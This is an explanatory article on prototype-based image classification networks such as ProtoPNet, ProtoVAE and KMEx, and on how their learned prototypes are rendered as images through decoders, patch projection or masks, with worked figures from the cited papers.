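# Prototype-based image classification and how prototypes are mapped back to pixels

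## What is a prototype, and why is it hard to show as an image?

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with reference points learned during training, called prototypes. Because this comparison determines the class, a person who could see the prototypes could in principle see which known case the image resembled and why it was put in that class. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, counted 53 papers from leading venues between 2019 and 2025 on prototype networks that compare parts of the input, 42 of them about images. They concluded that these networks are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining an ordinary network after the fact.

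Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, gave a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker to ProtoPNet, a network they had built to tell bird species apart. One of ProtoPNet's prototypes for that species matched most strongly at the bird's head, with a similarity score of 6.499, and another matched at its wing, with a score of 4.392. ProtoPNet weights such scores and adds them up for each species, and it identified the bird correctly. The network compared lists of numbers, but the explanation that accompanies its answer puts the bird's head next to a picture of another woodpecker's head, which makes it look as though the network had compared two pictures.

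### From pixels to latent vectors

The encoder, written f, is the part of the network that produces those numbers. It takes an image x, which is an array of pixel values, and returns a code f(x), made up of one or more vectors in a latent space. Training adjusts the encoder so that distances in this space help tell classes apart.

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, a stack of layers that slide small filters across the output of the layer below. It converts a bird photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The vector at one position is called a latent patch.

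In most networks, the top-left latent patch in this grid depends on more than the top-left 32 × 32 pixels. The output of a 3 × 3 filter depends on nine pixels, the output of a second 3 × 3 filter on top of it depends on 25, and the region keeps growing with depth. The set of pixels that can influence an internal value is its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) summarises a layer by the average number of pixels in the receptive fields of its outputs, and argues that the receptive field controls which region a prototype can localise. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) point out in *FeatInv* that receptive fields in deep networks tend to be so broad that a viewer learns little from them.

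A prototype in ProtoPNet is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 latent patches, and converts it into a similarity score

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors coincide. The score rises as the distance falls. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If one neglects ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each prototype the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the number it passes on measures how strongly the part occurs somewhere in the image.

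These are part prototypes, meaning that each stands for a piece of an image. The earlier *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses whole-image prototypes. Its encoder turns a handwritten digit into one vector of 40 numbers, and each of its 15 prototypes is a vector of the same length that stands for an entire digit. Part prototypes allow finer comparisons, because a bird's head and its wing can match different prototypes. But it is then unclear which pixels each vector stands for, a problem that whole-image prototypes don't have.

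In prototype networks, "prototype" means a learned reference point in latent space or, in some recent designs, a probability distribution over that space. In few-shot learning, where a network must recognise a class from a handful of examples, it often means the average of the examples' codes. Li and colleagues note that this average need not resemble an actual image.

Experiments on these networks rely on a few public datasets. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is usually used to test part prototypes. Stanford Cars has photographs of 196 car models. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten everyday classes, such as cats and trucks, each 32 × 32 pixels.

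### Older methods, in which the prototype was already a picture

Methods that classify by comparison with known cases are much older than ProtoPNet, and most of the older ones did not need to translate a prototype into pixels. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new image the label of the most similar stored image, and that stored image is the explanation. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) looked for a small set of training examples to keep as prototypes. They wanted as many examples as possible to lie within a fixed radius of a prototype of their own class, and as few as possible to lie within that radius of a prototype of another class. On a set of 7,291 digits from postal codes, their most accurate selection kept 3,372 images and misclassified 2.49 per cent of the test digits, against 3.09 per cent for nearest neighbours with the full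 set. They warn that the lower figure is slightly optimistic, because it is the best of many settings on the test data. The selection kept only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, because people write that digit in much the same way.

The Bayesian Case Model (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts data into groups, picks one actual observation as the prototype of each group, and marks the features that matter for it. For images of digits, the features are raw pixels, including blank ones, and an empty area on the left helps to separate a 7 from a 9. In a test with 24 participants, people assigned recipes to the correct group 85.9 per cent of the time when they saw the ingredients of a prototype recipe, compared with 71.3 per cent when they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model. Bag-of-visual-words systems are closer to part prototypes. They describe patches of an image with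 SIFT, a hand-designed summary of local appearance, and compare them with a vocabulary of typical patches. Chen and colleagues observe that these systems learn the vocabulary separately from both the feature extraction and the final classifier.

None of these methods compares images through a jointly trained encoder, and this makes them less accurate. Li and colleagues remark that classifiers which work on raw pixels or hand-made features tend to perform poorly on images. Even on the postal digits, Bien and Tibshirani needed a special distance, which discounts differences such as stroke thickness and orientation, to reach an error rate of 2.49 per cent. They also noticed a conflict that becomes more severe once the encoder is a neural network. Methods that may place a prototype anywhere, such as K-means, which averages the members of a cluster, can make fewer errors. But the averages were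 less sharp and less varied than real digits, and for some data an average is meaningless (their example is a linear combination of hundreds of English words).

### The missing map from codes to images

A learned encoder turns images into vectors that can be usefully compared by distance, but the vectors can't be viewed as images. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) describes the general structure. An encoder f maps an image to latent space, and a classifier g uses a similarity function to map the latent vector to a class. Both maps run in one direction only. The prototypes are in latent space, so showing one as an image requires a third map, the interpretation map h, from latent space back to images.

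Neither f nor g determines h, and designers have chosen different ones. Li and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that redraws images from their codes. Chen and colleagues replaced each prototype with the nearest latent patch of a training image and displayed a piece of that image. Carmichael and colleagues built an encoder with an exact inverse. In some cases nobody has found a usable h. Elhadri and colleagues mention MMPNet, a network whose prototypes encode patterns over time across several kinds of data and have no rendering a person could read.

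An ordinary encoder f has no inverse that could serve as h, in part because many images share a code. The encoder of Li and colleagues maps 784 pixel values to 40 numbers, and no continuous map from 784 dimensions to 40 can give every input a different output. ProtoPNet's encoder reduces 150,528 input values to at most 25,088. Common layers also discard information even when they keep the number of dimensions the same. A rectifier, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so inputs that differ only in how negative that number is become identical from there on. Much of this loss is deliberate, since a good bird classifier should ignore lighting and pose and therefore give nearly the same code to pictures that differ only in those respects.

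In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) showed that different images can have practically the same code. They took the code of 1,000 numbers that a standard network produced for a photograph near the end of its computation. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the image's code close to the photograph's, with a penalty that discouraged results unlike natural images. They recovered five different pictures from the same code, all practically equivalent to the network.

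Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a similar search at successive stages of ten vision networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. People did worse when the matched stage was later in the network. At the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance and many of the images looked like noise, but the networks still classified the images as they had classified the originals. Once two inputs have the same representation at one stage of a feedforward network, no later stage can separate them. None of the ten was a prototype network, but ProtoPNet takes its encoder from the same broad family of image classifiers, so there is little reason to expect each of its latent vectors to correspond to a single recognisable picture.

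If a code fits many images, something other than the code has to determine which one is shown. In a search for a matching image, the result depends on the starting point, the penalty, and the assumptions about what images look like (Shu, 2026, *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*). In learned methods, it depends on the training data. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes networks that reconstruct images from their features. These networks restored colour and brightness that some of the features had lost, which they could only do because they had learned what natural images are usually like.

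Neukirch and colleagues did the same with a far stronger generator, a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They steered it with the feature map of ResNet50, a standard classifier. This map is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The pictures looked like real photographs. When the team ran them through ResNet50, the top class for the original image was among the top five for the new one in 87 per cent of cases, and was again the top class in 63 per cent. With two newer classifiers, the top-five figure rose to 94 and 95 per cent. So the generated picture is a plausible example of an image that fits the code, though often only approximately. Its realism comes from the generator and is little evidence of how much of the visible detail was in the code.

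The opposite failure also occurs, because many latent vectors do not encode any image. The encoder of Li and colleagues ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so every code lies inside a 40-dimensional cube. A sigmoid gets very close to 0 or 1 only when its input is very large in magnitude, and the inputs here are bounded because the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are fixed. A margin along the walls of the cube therefore contains no codes, and there may be gaps in the interior as well. Li and colleagues start their prototypes at random points of this cube, and training moves them in small steps. A term in the training objective pulls each prototype towards the code of some training image, but does not force the two to match. A prototype that ends up in a gap corresponds to no image, so any picture of it shows a neighbour or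 an extrapolation.

### A built-in comparison with a post hoc picture

An explanation is built in if it describes a step the network carried out to reach its answer, and post hoc if it comes from a separate procedure that takes no part in the decision. Li and colleagues object to post hoc explanations because one can often construct several convincing but conflicting accounts of the same classification, none of which is the real reason for it. Their example is activation maximisation, a search for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit of a network. The search alone tends to return grey, unreadable images, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking ones. The resulting image then reflects both the network's computation and the added preference.

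Prototype networks were meant to escape this objection, and their comparisons do, because changing one of the woodpecker's similarity scores changes the total for its species. But ProtoPNet draws the picture separately from the decision. It enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the image, keeps the top 5 per cent of the values, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. Keeping the top 20 per cent instead would produce a larger rectangle with more of the bird in it, but every score and prediction would stay the same. The statement that this head looks like that head therefore combines a fact about the computation, that two vectors are close together, with a claim that these vectors represent these two heads, and that claim depends on the drawing rule.

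Carmichael and colleagues count whole-image prototype networks as intrinsically explainable. They report that the field usually regards part-level pictures as post hoc, except in networks that limit their receptive fields or process an image piece by piece. Calling whole-image networks intrinsically explainable is somewhat generous. The decoder in Li and colleagues' network influences the encoder during training, but removing it afterwards would not change how the network classifies any digit.

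## How can a decoder draw a prototype, and where does it fail?

Li and colleagues trained their decoder, g, together with the classifier so that they could turn any prototype into an image and look at it.

### An autoencoder with a prototype layer

The encoder f and the decoder g form an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained so that g(f(x)) resembles x. For handwritten digits, the encoder has four convolutional layers, each of which roughly halves the width and height, from 28 × 28 down to 2 × 2. Its output has ten values at each of the four positions, which gives a code of 40 numbers. The decoder goes through the same sizes in reverse. To draw a prototype p, one arranges its 40 numbers in the same 2 × 2 grid, with ten at each position, and computes g(p).

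Classification uses only the code f(x). The prototype layer computes the squared distance from f(x) to each of the m prototypes. A linear layer then takes a learned weighted sum of these distances for each class, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities. With one prototype per class and a fixed weight of −1 between each prototype and its class, the network would predict the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues let the network learn the weights instead, because one rarely knows in advance how many prototypes a class needs.

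Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂.

The first, E, is the cross-entropy, which penalises wrong or hesitant classifications. The other three are averages of squared distances:

- R = average over training images x of ‖g(f(x)) − x‖²
- R₁ = average over prototypes p of the smallest ‖p − f(x)‖² for any training image x
- R₂ = average over training images x of the smallest ‖f(x) − p‖² for any prototype p

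R is the only term that involves the decoder g, so without it g would not learn to produce images. R also keeps the encoder from discarding too much of an image for any decoder to restore it. R₁ discourages prototypes from settling in parts of the latent space far from any encoded training image. R₂ encourages the prototypes to spread out so that every training image has one nearby. Computing R₁ exactly would require a pass through the whole training set at every step, so the team took the minimum over a random batch of 250 images.

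Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-rendered pictures of cars. When they removed R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only R₂, some prototypes were very similar and the set no longer covered the data.

### Digits, cars and clothes

On MNIST, the network classified 99.22 per cent of the test digits correctly. A version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer reached 99.24 per cent, and a version that also lacked the decoder reached 99.23 per cent. These gaps amount to one or two of the 10,000 test images.

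The autoencoder's squared error averaged 4.22 per image. Spread over 784 pixels, that is a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The 15 decoded prototypes are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting. There are three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of each other digit, and the 6s differ in slant and in where the loop closes.

A large distance from a prototype should count against its class, so the weight between the two is normally strongly negative, such as −25.66 for the prototype that looks like a 0. One exception looks like a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are more negative than its weight for 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that the figure would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 with two of its ends joined. Someone who saw only the picture would take it for evidence of a 2, so readers need to see the weights even when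 the picture is sharp.

On the car images, the network had to identify which of eleven angles the car was viewed from. It classified 93.5 per cent of the 154 test images correctly, one image fewer than a version without the interpretable parts (94.2 per cent). All eleven decoded cars had the same average colour. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the network reached 89.95 per cent accuracy, within the range of ordinary convolutional networks of similar size. The decoded garments had lost details such as stripes and collars.

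Li and colleagues interpret the missing colour and detail as a sign that the network learned which information matters for the task. They may be right, but the form of R could also explain the loss. The picture with the lowest expected squared error for a given code is the average of all the images that share that code. If 40 numbers are too few to record stripes, the decoder draws a plain shirt even where stripes would have helped the classifier. Thin lines also contribute little to R, so a code could contain a trace of them that affects the classification but hardly shows in the drawing.

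### Why the decoder is only an approximate inverse

The reconstruction term R trains the decoder only on the codes of training images, and a prototype is usually not one of them. Li and colleagues therefore rely on continuity. If the decoder g is continuous and a prototype p lies very close to f(x), the code of a training image x, then g(p) should look like x. Continuity doesn't specify how close p must be, because a steep decoder can turn a small step in latent space into a large change in the picture. Farther from the codes, training barely constrains g(p), which may be a blur, a mixture of neighbouring images, or a clean picture of something that p does not represent.

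Encoding the picture again would expose the error. An exact inverse would give f(g(p)) = p, but none of the four terms requires this. If f(g(p)) differs from p, the picture's encoding is at a different distance from the input than the prototype is. Classification doesn't use g(p), so good accuracy is not evidence that the picture matches the prototype.

Natural photographs are harder to decode than centred digits because they vary in many more ways, and a short code leaves out more of that variation. Chen and colleagues state that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it learns from natural images, and give this as a reason for using patches of training images instead. Their group includes three of the four people who designed the decoder network, so they are criticising their own earlier work.

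### ProtoVAE: a latent space with fewer gaps

In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) kept the decoder and tried to make decoding from the latent space more reliable. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps each image to a narrow bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and spread σ, instead of a single point. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from a random point drawn from that distribution, so it also learns to decode points near the images' codes.

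An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls all clouds towards one bell curve at the origin. ProtoVAE has a separate bell curve around every prototype. For an image of class k, the penalty is

Σⱼ wⱼ · KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(φₖⱼ, I)),

where φₖⱼ is the j-th prototype of the class, KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and the weights wⱼ grow with the image's similarity to each prototype. The penalty gathers the codes of a class around its prototypes, which should put the prototypes in regions where the decoder has had practice. A further term pushes the prototypes of a class apart, by keeping their offsets from the class average close to perpendicular.

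ProtoVAE scored 99.4 per cent on MNIST, 91.9 on Fashion-MNIST, 92.2 on SVHN's photographs of house numbers and 87.5 on QuickDraw's sketches. An ordinary network with the same encoder scored 99.2, 91.5, 92.3 and 86.7. The decoder therefore did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the decoded prototypes were blurred, most of all on CIFAR-10.

Gautam and colleagues defend blurred prototypes on the grounds that each shows the true average of a group of images, whereas a sharp training image shows only one member. They placed the three nearest training images next to several prototypes, and the groups made sense: the nearest images to one dog prototype were white dogs on dark backgrounds, and the nearest to a banana prototype were bananas that face left. A blurred average works when the members of a group share a visible outline, but less well when the class depends on a fine detail, because averaging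 removes fine details first. The team concedes that the explanations can only be as good as the decoder, and suggests more expressive generators, such as normalizing flows.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, counts "ghosted" prototypes, those that are not the nearest prototype to any training image. ProtoVAE had none on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but 64 per cent of its prototypes were ghosted on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 56 per cent on QuickDraw. ProtoVAE's linear classifier still uses the distance to a ghosted prototype. But such a prototype probably lies where codes are sparse, and the decoder is least reliable there.

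### KMEx: a real image from nearby

KMEx, introduced in the same 2023 work, has no decoder and leaves the encoder unchanged. It starts from a trained classifier and collects the codes of each class's training images. K-means clustering then divides each class's codes into a few groups, usually five, and the average of each group becomes a prototype. KMEx discards the classifier's final layer and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. To show a prototype, it displays the training image whose code is closest to it.

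With a ResNet34 encoder, the accuracy of KMEx stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on seven datasets. No prototype was a ghost, as expected, since k-means rarely leaves a cluster empty when there are so few clusters. The clustering step also seems necessary. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) compares KMEx prototypes in a ResNet34 with the linear classifier's weight vectors, which could also be read as prototypes, one per class. The weight vectors were scattered and rarely close to their own class, even after rescaling, while the KMEx prototypes lay inside their clusters.

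The picture is always sharp because it is a training photograph, the one whose code is nearest to the prototype. But the prototype is an average of many codes, and even the nearest one may be some distance from it. Gautam and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that k-means is unlikely to put a prototype far from the data. In 2022, however, they had criticised other methods for substituting the nearest training image for a prototype that had no picture of its own.

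Their two sets of experiments also weaken one argument for decoders. In 2022, ProtoVAE scored 87.5 per cent on QuickDraw and ProtoPNet 58.7, and the team attributed the gap to the requirement that ProtoPNet's prototypes come from training data. In 2023, with the larger ResNet34 encoder and whole-image prototypes in both networks, ProtoPNet scored 87.8 and ProtoVAE 85.1. The earlier gap seems to have had more to do with the set-up than with a decoder's freedom to draw prototypes that aren't in the training data.

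### A decoder that only masks

*Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes DProtoNet, a network that forms each prototype by averaging features from several altered copies of a training image. Its decoder searches for a mask, a grid of values that dims parts of the training image, instead of drawing a picture from a vector. The search aims to keep the features of the dimmed image close to the prototype, while a penalty pushes as many mask values as possible towards zero. The decoder repeats the search for grids of several sizes, then enlarges the resulting masks and adds them up to make a heat map.

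Every visible pixel therefore comes from a real photograph, and the classifier does not need to produce readable prototypes. On CUB, with a ResNet50 encoder, DProtoNet reached 80.9 per cent accuracy, against 78.1 for ProtoPNet. But the mask is a post hoc explanation. Peng and colleagues offer a proof that regions which contribute more receive higher mask values, assuming that the contributions of separate regions add up. This assumption may not hold in a deep network, where an eye and a beak together may contribute much more than the sum of their separate contributions.

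### Feeding the picture back to the classifier

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Glaucoma Detection*, Singh, Vivek and colleagues more directly addressed the worry that the classifier never used the decoder's picture. They first trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of the retina and gave its decoder the class to draw. To avoid blur, they added a discriminator, the part of a generative adversarial network that learns to distinguish real image patches from artificial ones. They then froze the decoder and trained the classifier. For each prototype vector, the decoder draws a picture and the classifier's encoder turns that picture into features. The network then compares these features with those of the input photograph.

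The network now compares the input with f(g(p)) itself, so the gap between f(g(p)) and p no longer matters. Accuracy fell slightly. On 146 test photographs, a VGG16 network scored 95.2 per cent with drawn prototypes and 95.9 per cent without, a difference of one photograph, while a ResNet50 classified three fewer correctly. ProtoVAE scored at most 93.2 per cent, though with smaller input images, and its prototypes were extremely blurry. The new prototypes for glaucoma showed an enlarged optic cup (the hollow at the head of the optic nerve), one of the main signs of the disease.

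An experiment on MNIST shows that much of this clarity came from the decoder. When Singh and colleagues did not tell the decoder which digit to draw, several prototypes became mixtures of 2 and 3 or of 7 and 9. Accuracy was still 99.13 per cent, compared with 99.17 per cent for the version with clean digits, even though the mixed prototypes did not look like any single digit. The classifier does use the drawn picture in its decision, but it may respond to features that a viewer would overlook.

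### When the prototype is itself an image

A model can also do without a decoder by making each prototype an array of pixels. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) does this for text. It turns a document into an image in which each word is a pixel and each sentence is a row, with extra rows that mark the changes between sentences. Hue represents topic, saturation represents sentiment, and brightness represents emphasis. Each class has two prototypes in the same format, each 15 rows high and 32 pixels wide. The same encoder processes the document and the prototypes, and the network aligns their rows in order before it measures the distance between them.

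A prototype learned directly as pixels needs no decoding, which removes that source of error. However, the model still compares encodings, so a difference that is obvious to the eye may have little effect on the comparison. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki also report that an unconstrained prototype drifts towards a constant array or towards noise that lowers the training loss, so they tie each prototype to a starting image obtained by clustering. Removing that tie changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

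The network classified 41.5 per cent of product reviews correctly across ten classes, 20.6 points below the 62.1 per cent that an ordinary softmax classifier reached on the same image representation. The loss arose in the matching by distance. The image form does not seem to have caused it, because an otherwise identical network with vector prototypes scored lower, at 39.1 per cent, and the image version was ahead in all three repeated runs. The prototype network also trailed the softmax classifier on film reviews, with 69.8 per cent against 85.1, and by a wider margin on newsgroup posts in 20 classes, with 17.8 against 44.5. The gaps might narrow with more training, which here covered only six passes through 10,000 documents.

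These figures come from documents, so they do not show how well free pixel prototypes would perform on photographs. The pictures are also harder to read than photographs because a viewer has to learn what each colour means. To make the prototypes legible, the designers added a component that converts each pixel back into likely words, so this method also uses a decoder.

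## How does a prototypical-part network classify an image?

ProtoPNet was the first prototypical-part network, a kind of network that scores each class by how strongly part prototypes match somewhere in the image. At intervals during training, Chen and colleagues replaced each prototype with a latent patch from a training photograph, so every prototype in the finished network could be traced to a photograph without a decoder.

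### From a photograph to 2,000 scores

The encoder starts with the convolutional layers of an existing classifier. The team tried six classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, all already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added two more convolutional layers with 1 × 1 filters, which recombine the numbers at each grid position without mixing in the neighbours. The last layer ends in a sigmoid, so every number in the 49 latent patches lies between 0 and 1.

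Each of the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. The prototypes are assigned to species before training, so that every species has some, and each starts as a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1. A prototype can span several neighbouring grid positions, but in the experiments each was the size of a single latent patch. Accuracy suffered when species had too few prototypes, but once they had enough, adding more did not improve it.

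For every photograph, the network computes the squared distance from each prototype to each latent patch, which comes to 98,000 distances. *Similarity or distance?*, a question on the forum for the programming library PyTorch, quotes the lines of the published code that do this. The questioner could not see how the code measured distance, because it slides the prototypes over the feature map like ordinary filters, and an ordinary filter measures a kind of similarity. The answer lies in the expansion

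‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖²,

where z is a latent patch and p a prototype. The filter operation produces z·p for all positions at once, and the code then adds the two squared lengths. The arithmetic is therefore nearly as cheap as that of a normal layer, but the result behaves differently. The output of an ordinary filter keeps growing as the numbers in z grow, whereas the distance is smallest when z equals p. A prototype thus has a definite best match, namely a latent patch identical to it, and that makes it possible to put a real latent patch in its place.

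With ε set to 0.0001, the score s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) is 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, 2.40 at 0.1, 4.61 at 0.01 and 6.81 at 0.001. Two identical vectors score 9.21, the maximum. Over most of this range, the score rises by a little over two points each time the squared distance shrinks tenfold. At large distances, the score barely changes. A prototype at a squared distance of 20 from the nearest patch scores 0.05, and one at 40 scores 0.02, so prototypes that match nothing in the photograph contribute very little.

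The 49 scores of one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the highest, which leaves 2,000 numbers for the whole photograph, and discards where in the grid each best match occurred. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by a weight for each species and adds up the products:

logit of species k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ sⱼ.

A logit is a class's total score before the softmax. The layer that computes the logits has no constant term, so a species' logit depends only on the prototypes.

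### The red-bellied woodpecker, point by point

Chen and colleagues published part of the calculation for an image of a red-bellied woodpecker, with three prototypes of that species and three of the red-cockaded woodpecker. The squared distances in this table are calculated from the published scores, again with ε at 0.0001.

| Prototype's species | Score | Squared distance | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
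| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 0.012 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied (third prototype) | 3.890 | 0.021 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 0.094 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 0.14 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 0.17 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

Solving the score formula for d² gives d² = (1 − εeˢ) / (eˢ − 1). For the head, e to the power 6.499 is about 664, so the squared distance is 0.0014. A smaller ε would hardly change this, since even an ε of zero gives 0.0015. The vectors for the head in the photograph and the prototype are therefore nearly identical. If they have 128 numbers each, the shortest length the team considered, they differ by about 0.003 per number on a scale from 0 to 1.

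The wing is almost nine times as far from its prototype in squared distance, yet its score is only a third lower. Because the score is logarithmic, one very close match can't dominate the total, and two decent matches scoring 3.9 each add more than it does. The total therefore depends on all ten prototypes of a species. The red-bellied woodpecker's total is 32.736, of which the three printed rows supply 16.929. Nearly all of the remaining 15.807 presumably comes from the other seven prototypes, at a little over two points each. The printed explanation therefore omits almost half of the evidence, although anyone with the network could list it.

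The red-cockaded woodpecker's total is 16.886. This logit is 15.85 lower than the red-bellied woodpecker's, so the softmax makes the red-bellied woodpecker about 7.6 million times as probable.

### Stage one: shaping the latent space

CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. The team enlarged the training set, to roughly 1,200 photographs per species in an early version of the work, by rotating, skewing, shearing, distorting and mirroring the originals. They also cropped each photograph to the bird using the bounding boxes that come with the dataset.

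In the first stage, they adjust the encoder and the prototypes together and leave the last layer alone. Training minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep.

The two terms added to the cross-entropy, the cluster cost and the separation cost, are averages over the training images x:

- Clst = average of the smallest ‖z − p‖² for any latent patch z of x and any prototype p of x's own class
- Sep = − average of the smallest ‖z − p‖² for any latent patch z of x and any prototype p of another class

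Lowering Clst brings at least one patch of every training photograph close to a prototype of its species. Lowering Sep, which has a minus sign, pushes the patches of a photograph away from the prototypes of other species. In the early version, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 0.1, so Clst was weighted ten times as heavily as Sep.

For each photograph, each term depends only on the closest pair of patch and prototype. The cluster cost is low for a photograph of a cardinal if one patch closely matches one of the cardinal's ten prototypes. The other nine need not match anything or differ from one another. The labels give only the species name, not the location of the head or wing, so a prototype becomes a "head prototype" only if heads help distinguish that species from others.

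During this stage, the last-layer weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Chen and colleagues intended the negative weight to discourage patches from resembling prototypes of the wrong species. The algebra suggests that it does less than this. Write Sₖ for the summed scores of species k's prototypes and T for the sum of all 2,000 scores. The logit of species k is then

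Sₖ − 0.5(T − Sₖ) = 1.5 Sₖ − 0.5 T.

T is the same for every species, and a term shared by all the logits has no effect on the softmax. The network therefore produces exactly the same probabilities as it would with weights of 1.5 and 0. Even with those weights, a match with a jay's prototype would lower the cardinal's probability, because it would raise the jay's logit. The −0.5 makes the probabilities more sensitive to differences in score, but it adds no separate penalty for resembling the wrong species.

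### Stage two: replacing each prototype with a real patch

At the end of the first stage, a prototype is a free vector that usually coincides with no latent patch of any photograph. The second stage, projection, moves it to one:

pⱼ ← the z in Zⱼ with the smallest ‖z − pⱼ‖²,

where Zⱼ contains every latent patch of every training photograph of the prototype's own species. The restriction to one species matters for the explanation. Without it, a prototype that counts as evidence for a cardinal could end up with a picture of a summer tanager, which has a similar red body.

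In *ProtoPNet*, the code package that accompanies their article, Chen, Li and colleagues keep two copies of the training set, one altered and one original. They use the altered photographs in the first stage and only the originals for projection, so that no prototype is pictured as a skewed or distorted bird. Each species has about 30 originals with 49 latent patches each, which gives a prototype about 1,470 candidates.

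Two prototypes of a species can end up on the same latent patch, which makes them identical. In an example from the early version, a photograph of a common tern activated two identical common tern prototypes, each with a weight of 1.323. The team regards this as harmless because the pair can be treated as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. The prediction is the same either way, but the network then has fewer than ten distinct parts to show for that species, and the duplicated part counts double.

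Projection takes little time because it needs one pass over the training photographs and the same distance calculation as before. The team projected the prototypes after every ten passes of the first stage, then continued training. Changing the encoder moves the latent patches so that they no longer coincide with the prototypes, so the encoder of a finished network must stay fixed after the last projection.

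### Stage three: refitting the last layer

The third stage respects that limit. It leaves the encoder and the prototypes as they are and adjusts only the last-layer weights, to minimise

cross-entropy + λ Σ |wₖⱼ|,

where the sum runs over every pair of a species k and a prototype j that belongs to some other species. With 200 species and 2,000 prototypes there are 400,000 weights, and the penalty applies to 398,000 of them. Penalties on absolute values, known as L1 penalties, tend to push small weights all the way to zero. Because the scores are now fixed numbers, the objective is convex: it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one, and simple optimisation methods work reliably.

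This stage is meant to improve accuracy, which it does, and to change the form of the explanation. With weights of −0.5, a bird could be classified as a cardinal partly because it lacks a jay's wing. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on such elimination and more on what the bird does resemble. The penalty does not apply to the 2,000 weights that link prototypes to their own species, and in the woodpecker example the six printed ones have moved from 1 to between 1.046 and 1.180. These small differences let the network give more weight to some parts than others, but most of the variation in the points comes from the scores.

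### How much can projection change a prediction?

Moving a prototype changes its distance to every image, so projection could undo some of what the first stage learned. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when a prediction is safe. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before the move, a its position afterwards, and z the image's latent patch nearest to b. The theorem assumes that for some number δ between 0 and 1:

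- z is still the image's nearest latent patch after the prototype has moved to a.
- For prototypes of the correct class, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1) ‖z − b‖, and ‖z − b‖² ≤ 1 − δ.
- For all other prototypes, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- The last-layer weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between a prototype and any other class.

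Under these conditions the logit of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ)),

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the two highest logits differ by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

The bound follows from the score formula. For the correct class, the conditions limit growth in the squared distance to z to a factor of 1 + δ, so the denominator d² + ε grows by at most that factor. They also keep the original numerator, d² + 1, at or below 2 − δ. Each prototype's score can therefore fall by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the total over the class's m′ prototypes can fall by at most m′ times that amount.

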